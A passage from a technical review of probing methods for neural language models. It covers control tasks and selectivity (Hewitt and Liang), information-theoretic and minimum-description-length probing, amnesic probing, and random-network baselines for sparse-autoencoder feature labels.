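|---|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio | ICLR 2017, workshop | Linear | Yes, on MNIST |
| Adi and colleagues | ICLR 2017, main track | MLP | No |
| Conneau and colleagues | ACL 2018 | MLP | Yes |

Alain and Bengio's paper, which popularized the word "probe", appeared at ICLR in 2017 as a workshop poster rather than in the main track (ICLR, *Workshop Poster Sessions*, 2017).

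Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the same image classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, the probe's error was 99 percent on the raw pixels, 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. In a small MNIST network that had not yet been trained, the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its score meaningless, so for large networks they averaged the activations over the image or used a random sample of 1,000 activations. Their paper already contained both parts of the later critique, untrained networks and random labels.

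Adi and colleagues trained probes on vectors that each represented a whole sentence. The probes had to predict the sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. The vectors came from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. With the largest vectors, which had 1,000 numbers each, the probe identified the correct word order 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

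A plain average of word vectors reached 70 percent on the same task, although averaging destroys word order. To find out why, Adi and colleagues gave the probe only the two words, without the sentence vector. Accuracy for the average fell by about 3 points, so most of the score came from the tendency of some English words to precede others. Accuracy for the LSTM fell much further, which supports their conclusion that the LSTM's vectors contain word order.

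The probe also predicted sentence length from the average, with accuracies of 45 to 65 percent against a baseline of 20.1. Adi and colleagues attributed this to how averaging affects vector size. An average of n unrelated vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the average of 16 words is about half the size of the average of 4, and the probe could use that size to predict the number of words. Replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary lowered accuracy only slightly. The vectors did contain information about sentence length, but this came from averaging and not from anything a network had learned about sentences.

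Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. They tested encoders trained on translation, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and several other tasks. The table gives percent accuracies on five of the probing tasks for a bidirectional LSTM encoder that keeps the largest value in each position of its vectors.

| Task | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained on English–German translation | Trained on inference |
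|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 87.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 86.7 |
| Number of the subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 80.7 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 41.6 |
| Whether one word is a substitute | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 62.1 |

The untrained encoder, which had random LSTM weights but pretrained word vectors, beat the inference-trained encoder on all ten probing tasks. Yet the inference-trained encoder did best when Conneau and colleagues used the encoders for practical tasks, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful an encoder is.

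Conneau and colleagues discussed these results openly and concluded that the architecture itself must favour good sentence vectors. They also wrote that, after training, the encoders can detect odd sentences without having seen any. Their table gives little evidence that training helped with this, because translation training raised the score on substituted words from 73.3 to at most 73.4. The evidence is better for subject number, where training on English–German translation added about 5 points.

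### An early warning about untrained encoders

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared training tasks and included an untrained LSTM as a baseline. The probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, predicted the part of speech of each word in newspaper text, choosing from 45 tags. Zhang and Bowman varied how much labelled text the probe was trained on. In the table, the simple baseline gives each word its most frequent tag, and the untrained results come from the first LSTM layer.

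| Share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained encoder | Best trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1 percent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder beat the simple baseline by 3.9 points, more than half of the best trained encoder's 7.1-point gain. It did about as well on supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The baseline scored 71.6 percent on these, the untrained encoder 85.4 and the best trained encoder 93.1. The untrained encoder also beat encoders that had learned to reproduce their input. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, a reader could easily have taken 93.8 percent as proof that an encoder had learned grammar.

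Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing. An untrained LSTM mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours using random weights, but the mixtures for different words remain distinguishable. With enough examples, a probe can memorize that the vector for "toast" after "a" was labelled a noun. To test this, they trained probes to predict the neighbouring words from a single vector. The untrained encoders did better than every trained one.

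They concluded that the trained encoders had learned real grammar, because the encoders' higher tagging scores could not come from making words easier to identify. The results with 1 percent of the data support this, but part of that advantage comes from information about single words rather than sentences. Without any context, a probe scored 89.7 percent on the best trained word vectors and at most 79.5 percent on random ones. Words with similar uses have similar trained vectors, so the probe can often tag a word it never saw during its own training.

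### A random label for every word

Probing an untrained encoder shows how much a probe can do without a trained network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and changed the labels instead. The paper appeared at EMNLP, another main conference on language processing.

A control task gives every word type v, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary, a label C(v) drawn at random. The word then keeps that label wherever it occurs:

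f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

where x₁ to x_T are the words of a sentence. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels from the same 45 tags, with about the same frequencies as in the real data. The network under study cannot have learned these labels, because nothing in its training text depends on them. They also follow no pattern, so the label of one word is no help in guessing another's. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and store the label separately. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

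Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Take the sentences "They drink a toast" and "They toast a drink", and suppose the random draw gives these labels:

| Word | Real tag in the first sentence | Real tag in the second sentence | Control label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | pronoun | noun |
| drink | verb | noun | determiner |
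| a | determiner | determiner | noun |
| toast | noun | verb | pronoun |

A probe that works as a lookup table, with one answer for each word, gets all eight control labels right. On the real task it gets six out of eight, because it tags "they" and "a" correctly both times but "drink" and "toast" only once each. Its selectivity is 75 − 100 = −25 points. Another probe might recognize each word's role from its vector but have no room to store a table. It would get all eight real tags right, and if it answered "noun" every time on the control task, it would get four out of eight, for a selectivity of 100 − 50 = 50 points.

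A control task can measure how much a probe memorizes only if the test words also occur in the training text. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed language models for whether two countries share a border, and randomly shuffled the answers for their control. Their probes were right 81 to 87 percent of the time on the real task and about 50 percent on the control, a selectivity of 30 to 37 points. But if no pair of countries appears in both the training and the test data, even a probe with unlimited memory would score about 50 percent on shuffled answers. Their control therefore compares accuracy with chance and does not measure how much a probe can memorize.

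Hewitt and Liang's other real task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "They drink a toast", the head of "a" is "toast" and the head of "toast" is "drink". The control version again picks at random, for each word type, whether its head is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. With only three options, a guess is right about a third of the time, far more often than with 45 part-of-speech tags, so selectivity is hard to compare between the two tasks.

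### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words. Each of its two LSTM layers produces a vector for every word based on its context. They trained the probes on 39,832 newspaper sentences. The tables show results for ELMo's first layer, and each cell gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order. Dropout here means setting a random 40 percent of the values to zero during training. The last column shows results with other limits, which Hewitt and Liang chose to raise selectivity.

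| Parts of speech | No limits | Dropout | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |

| Heads | No limits | Dropout | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
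| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

A bilinear probe is the pairwise counterpart of a linear probe. It scores a pair of words i and j by h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a learned matrix.

For parts of speech, the MLP with one hidden layer gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2, so nearly all of those units were unnecessary for the real task. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also reduced memorization at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences did too, though it greatly reduced real accuracy for heads.

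Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes, and Adi and colleagues had used a strong version of it. At strengths from 20 to 80 percent, it did not consistently make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective. It worked very well for the bilinear probe, giving a selectivity of 16.7, compared with 7.9 for the limits in the last column. This result contradicts Hewitt and Liang's claim that the right limits always beat dropout. Their text also gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without any limits, but their table gives 6.6, so the gap between bilinear probes and MLPs is smaller than it appears from the text.

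The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but it often mistook singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals. The linear probe made that error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate clues, the final "s" and the word's status as a name, into a category that ELMo's vectors did not themselves contain, but they did not test this.

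### Comparing ELMo's layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Each table cell gives part-of-speech accuracy and selectivity.

| | Untrained LSTM | First layer | Second layer |
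|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 31.4 |
| Parts of speech, MLP | 97.1 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 8.8 |
| Heads, bilinear | 79.9 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 6.2 |
| Heads, MLP | 86.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

With the linear probe, the first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily there and use it as a clue to the part of speech. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from this clue rather than from a better representation of grammar.

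"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" states that ELMo's second layer is more selective than the first with every probe, but the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer when predicting syntactic heads. Higher selectivity also doesn't prove that a layer represents parts of speech better. If two layers contained the same information about parts of speech, and one also made the words easier to identify, that layer would be less selective.

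The comparison with the untrained LSTM is more convincing. The MLP probe labeled parts of speech with 97.0 percent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1 percent from the untrained network, so accuracy alone gives no evidence that ELMo had learned anything about parts of speech. But the probe's accuracy on the control task was about 7 points lower with ELMo, which means it had less chance to rely on word identity. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have used something ELMo had learned.

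### Which conclusions the critique affected

The critique undermined the inference that a network encodes a property just because a probe predicts it accurately, especially for MLP probes that label each word. An accuracy of 97.3 percent is weak evidence when the same probe reaches 92.8 percent on random labels. The critique also removed the main reason to believe that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second, and it showed that dropout does not reliably prevent MLP probes from memorizing.

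High control-task accuracy means that a probe could have memorized the answers, not that it did so on the real task, so Hewitt and Liang's critique did not show that ELMo lacks information about parts of speech or syntax. In predicting syntactic heads, the same bilinear probe scored 89.7 percent on ELMo's first layer and 79.9 percent on the untrained LSTM, which is good evidence that training had added something. Hewitt and Liang accept that the more accurate MLPs may also have found syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot use. In 2020, an information-theoretic reply addressed how far a control task can discredit a probing result.

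Zhang and Bowman's ranking of language modelling above translation also survives. They used the same kind of probe for all their encoders, and the ranking held when they cut the probe's training data to 1% of the original amount.

Hewitt and Liang did not test the studies by Alain and Bengio, Adi and colleagues, or Conneau and colleagues. Alain and Bengio claimed only that a linear classifier could separate the classes better in deeper layers, which a linear probe measures directly. The other two studies mostly used labels for whole sentences, whereas control tasks assign labels to word types. For tense and number, Conneau and colleagues also kept the target verbs and nouns in the test data out of the training data, so the probe could not simply memorize their labels. Their results are still open to doubt because of the untrained encoders, but not because of Hewitt and Liang's numbers.

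Later researchers have had to combine the two checks for this reason. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven language models in six languages. For parts of speech, they used a control task, and selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo. For news topics, they instead compared the models with an untrained LSTM, and in Luganda some layers of the trained models scored below it.

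## 2020 to 2026: how far control tasks discredit a probing result

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high probe accuracy means that a network's vectors encode grammar or that the probe has learned the task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), presented at the language-processing conference ACL, called this a "false dichotomy". A probe's only input is the vectors, so if it learns to predict the tags of new words, the vectors must contain information about those tags.

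### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees the vector, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss on a large test set gives an upper limit for it. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on the language model BERT had an average loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have lowered that minimum to 3.11 bits. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because choosing a less accurate one for its selectivity only makes the estimate less precise.

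Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. It gives each word one fixed label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. A lookup table solves the control task best, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

The same framework has an awkward consequence. A network computes R from a sentence S, and no computation can add information about the tag:

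I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The two sides are equal if one can recover S from R. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because two different sentences will almost never produce the same vectors. Under that assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does.

This argument applies equally to untrained networks. A network with random weights also turns different sentences into different vectors, so it would preserve the information equally well. The vectors also identify each word, so they contain full information about Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that a successful probe proves the information is present, but its presence in this sense is almost no evidence of what a network has learned. They accept this and recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information, though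 they did not try to define ease of extraction.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The probes found more information about parts of speech in BERT's vectors in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8 percent of H(T). In the other six, BERT scored slightly lower, although in theory its vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. They attribute this to limited training data, from which a probe cannot learn to extract all the information. For grammatical relations between words, BERT scored higher in all eleven languages, by 1.2 to 12.2 percent.

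The disagreement about controls may be smaller than it looks. Hewitt and Liang randomized the labels and Pimentel and colleagues changed the vectors, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent if both are random.

### Counting bits

*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either one alone is easy to game. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine quality and effort in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

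In their online code, Alice sends the first block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label), summed over all later labels

Take 16 labels to send, with 16 possible values, so that each costs 4 bits without a probe. Suppose that a probe picks up real tags quickly and random ones slowly:

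| Labels | Real tags | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No probe, 16 bits | No probe, 16 bits |
| 5 to 8 | p = 1/2, 4 bits | p = 1/8, 12 bits |
| 9 to 16 | p = 0.9, 1.2 bits | p = 1/2, 8 bits |
| Total | 21.2 bits | 36 bits |

Even if the probe is 100 percent accurate on the last block for both tasks, the description lengths still differ, because the random labels took more examples to learn. A second version, the variational code, instead counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

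Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on the language model ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Each cell shows the result for real tags, followed by the result for the control task.

| | Accuracy, percent | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

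Description length separates the two tasks where accuracy fails to. On the input word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels needed 1.7 times as many bits (Voita and Titov write "twice"). Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these vectors. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of them, while description length was right in all ten. In the variational version, training also removed unneeded neurons. Hidden layers that started with 1,000 neurons kept 33 to 75 for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the control task.

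Some of this gap is inevitable, because thousands of unrelated random labels have no short description, whichever network produced the vectors. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one on the same real labels is a better test of what the network learned. Voita and Titov made this comparison on a larger collection of text, replacing all of ELMo's weights above the input word vectors with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy from the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. It also grew for both layers on six other tasks. The variational code was shorter for the untrained network in one of the 14 comparisons.

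Description length also ranks ELMo's first layer above its second for parts of speech, whereas selectivity had mostly favoured the second. But the first layer also has the shorter code for random labels, so its lead may again come from words being easier to identify there rather than from a better representation of grammar. The method remains in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

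### Two controls that disagree

In one case, the probe that ranked last on selectivity ranked first in a comparison with an untrained network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used the language model GPT-2 as its own probe. They gave it a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and it had to produce a symbol for the tag as the next word. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the text. For comparison, they trained a linear probe and an MLP on GPT-2's activations. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in points.

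| | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. But its accuracy on an untrained GPT-2 was barely above the 12.6 percent from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that prompting learns very little by itself. It was also the most accurate method on the trained network in all five language tasks that Li and colleagues tried.

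They trace the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe, since the network cannot have learned random labels. Control accuracy should then be about the same on any network, but on the untrained GPT-2 it fell from 74.5 to 7.7 percent for prompting and from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for the MLP. It therefore also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the network it is given.

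The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't make prompting the best probe. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in an untrained network may prevent the prefix from learning. In the trained network, the prefix got the random labels right for three quarters of the words, so it can memorize, and memorization may account for some of its 94.3 percent.

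The choice of probe also affected where GPT-2 seemed to store information. Of the five tasks, part-of-speech tagging appeared to rely on the lowest layers on average with the MLP probe, but on the highest with prompting.

### Information that a network does not need

Information that is easy to extract from a network may not affect its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a chosen property never varied. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tracking tense would not help an encoder with the task. They then probed the trained encoder for tense on ordinary sentences and compared it with an encoder trained on the same number of unfiltered pairs.

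The probes did about equally well after filtered and ordinary training. With an encoder that averages the outputs of a bidirectional LSTM, accuracy was 82.8 percent after filtered training and 82.9 percent after ordinary training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Filtering never lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points across four kinds of encoder and three properties (tense, subject number and object number). The probes could not have succeeded by memorizing the relevant words, since none of those verbs or nouns occurred in both the training and the test data.

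Much of the information that the probes detected came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized an averaging encoder with random word vectors instead and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. In a separate experiment on artificial data, probes recovered a property from the encoders at well above chance level, even though the property was pure noise for the encoders' task.

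Ravichander and colleagues identified tense by a rule that agreed with the original probing labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained after filtering. The experiment also does not show that an ordinary encoder ignores tense. But since a probe scores nearly the same whether or not tense was useful in training, its score cannot be used to determine whether the encoder relies on tense.

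### Removing a property

To find out whether a network uses a property, one can remove the property and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe, erased the direction it relied on from the vectors, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, each step replaces a vector h with

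h′ = h − (w · h) w

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). They then passed the vectors from BERT's last layer to the part that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
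|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing them did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information or something closely correlated with it. Probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property hurt prediction, but a test on only six properties has little power to detect one.

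The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Removing the relations took 738 directions out of 768-dimensional vectors, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this experiment, although it was trained mostly on hidden words. When the words were hidden, removing either the relations or random directions cut its accuracy from 57.0 to 4.7 percent. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, equal drops are no evidence that BERT uses the relations. With the words hidden, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use these boundaries a little after all.

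The method erases only what linear probes can detect, and it tests only the part of the network after the removal. BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers without using them again at the end.

Li and colleagues removed attention heads, the components that pass information between words, from GPT-2. Of the five properties they probed for, parts of speech had the highest probing accuracy, but removing the heads needed for named entities did the most damage. Removing those needed for semantic roles (who did what to whom) did hardly more damage than removing heads at random.

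### Control labels in a chain of reasoning

Researchers now often report selectivity as a check on their probes. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) got 96 percent on parts of speech and 63 percent on the control task. They accepted this selectivity of 33 points because it was in line with earlier probes. But there is no agreed threshold, and 63 percent on the control task still means the probe memorized a good deal.

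Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control to a shortcut in their own data. They probed two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering a question. They copied the activations from one position in this chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the position "recovering" if that answer was correct and "failed" if it was not. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the activations alone.

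The main worry here is position in the chain rather than a word's identity. Early positions are recovering more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls based on position. One gives each position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among all the chains at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but randomizes which questions succeed.

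The table gives averages over 25 reasoning tasks. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The shuffled labels are the better test of the shortcut, because a probe that read only the position could use the same success rates with real or shuffled labels. Such a probe would score about 0.55, so position explains little of the real result. Probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones in all 50 combinations of model and task. In the weakest case, Qwen on questions about causes, the score was 0.524, hardly better than guessing.

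Mehrafarin and Konstas also intervened on the models. For each question, they averaged the recovering and the failed states separately and computed a direction from the two averages. They did not use the probe's weights, because a linear classifier's weights also serve to cancel noise, a problem Kindermans and colleagues had described for saliency maps. Turning LLaMA's activations toward each question's direction raised its accuracy without written steps from 46 to 85 percent. But they had used the correct answers to identify the recovering states, so the gain does not show that the model could find these directions by itself. A direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46 percent. The intervention thus gives no evidence that the difference the probe detected across a task's questions leads to correct answers.

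### Reading a low selectivity score

Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies, so the same low score can have different causes. Hewitt and Liang's MLPs scored low on ELMo because they had enough capacity to memorize. Prompting scored low partly because the trained GPT-2 made words easy to identify. Qwen's probe for questions about causes had a selectivity of −0.02 against the random position labels because it barely beat chance on the real ones. Only the Qwen result suggests that the information is missing, or at least that a linear probe cannot read it. The score on the real labels would have suggested this without a control.

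When a probe is accurate on both the real and control tasks, low selectivity makes its accuracy poor evidence that the network has learned grammar, but doesn't suggest that the network has failed to learn it. On ELMo's first layer, the MLP that Voita and Titov tested had a selectivity of only 5.6 points, yet encoding the random labels took more than five times as many bits as encoding the real tags. The comparison with an untrained ELMo showed that training had made the tags easier to extract. These later tests supported much of the original probing result.

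High selectivity is also limited evidence that a model learned a property or uses it. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was fairly selective even on an untrained LSTM. The probes of Ravichander and colleagues could not have memorized the words they were tested on, but they still detected tense in encoders for which it was almost useless.

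## 2023 to 2026: random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a researcher to choose beforehand which property to look for. It splits a network's activations into thousands of parts, and a language model then describes each part in words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the technique to decades of work on sparse coding and note that by mid-2024 it worked on models with billions of parameters. But the scores for these descriptions, like probe accuracy, can be high even for a network with random weights.

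### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by approximating each activation vector x as

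x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is a learned direction of length 1, f_i(x) is how active that direction is for the input x, and b is a constant. Researchers call each direction, together with its activity, a feature. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the activities f_i, and the second half, the decoder, contains the directions d_i. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ Σ_i f_i(x), which keeps most activities at zero.

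Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, and also exactly 5 times the third. The penalty is lower when only the third direction is used, because its coefficient is 5, while the other two coefficients add up to 7.

Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and mainly studied one with a dictionary of 4,096 features. Replacing the layer's activations with that autoencoder's approximation kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting text.

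### Labelling the features

Thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude 2 label them. For each feature, Claude received up to 49 snippets of text with the feature's activity marked on a scale from 0 to 9, and wrote a short description. In a new session, it used only that description to predict the feature's activity in 60 other snippets. The label score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. It measures how easily one can describe when a feature is active, which can be easy even if the network hasn't learned anything.

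For a second score, Claude used the description to sort 100 possible next words, half of them words that the feature makes more likely and half random. The autoencoder isn't trained on a feature's effect on the next word, so a good result is better evidence about the network.

### The control of 2023

Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled network. The median label score was higher for the scrambled network than for the trained one.

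They traced this to features that respond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). The scrambled network had more of these features, and they were more strictly tied to their token, so a description such as "the word 'file'" predicts their activity almost perfectly. Among the other features, the trained network's scored higher, while the scrambled network's did about as badly as single neurons.

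The next-word score did separate the networks. Median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained network's features and 50 percent, the level of guessing, for the scrambled network's. Human raters also scored the trained network's features higher, but their ratings depended partly on whether a feature had sensible effects on the next word, which a scrambled network's features cannot have.

The article appeared on the web without conference review. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites its control as evidence that label scores effectively separate trained from random one-layer networks, but the article's appendix reports a higher median overall label score for the scrambled network than for the trained one.

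### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues extended the control to deeper networks, following the 2018 weight-randomization test for saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders at many layers of each model, in five versions:

| Version | Weights | Word vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
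| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise every time a word occurs |

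In the noise control, a word looks different to the network each time it occurs, so labels should fail.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The same model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a snippet were ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

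On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random versions scored lower on the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

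The label score also did not reflect some large differences between autoencoders. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues compared their standard autoencoder, which uses 32 features at a time, with a tiny one that uses four. The two differed clearly on measures of reconstruction but had similar label scores. The score did fall in later layers when they trained an autoencoder on only a million tokens, so it can detect some bad autoencoders.

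### One word or many

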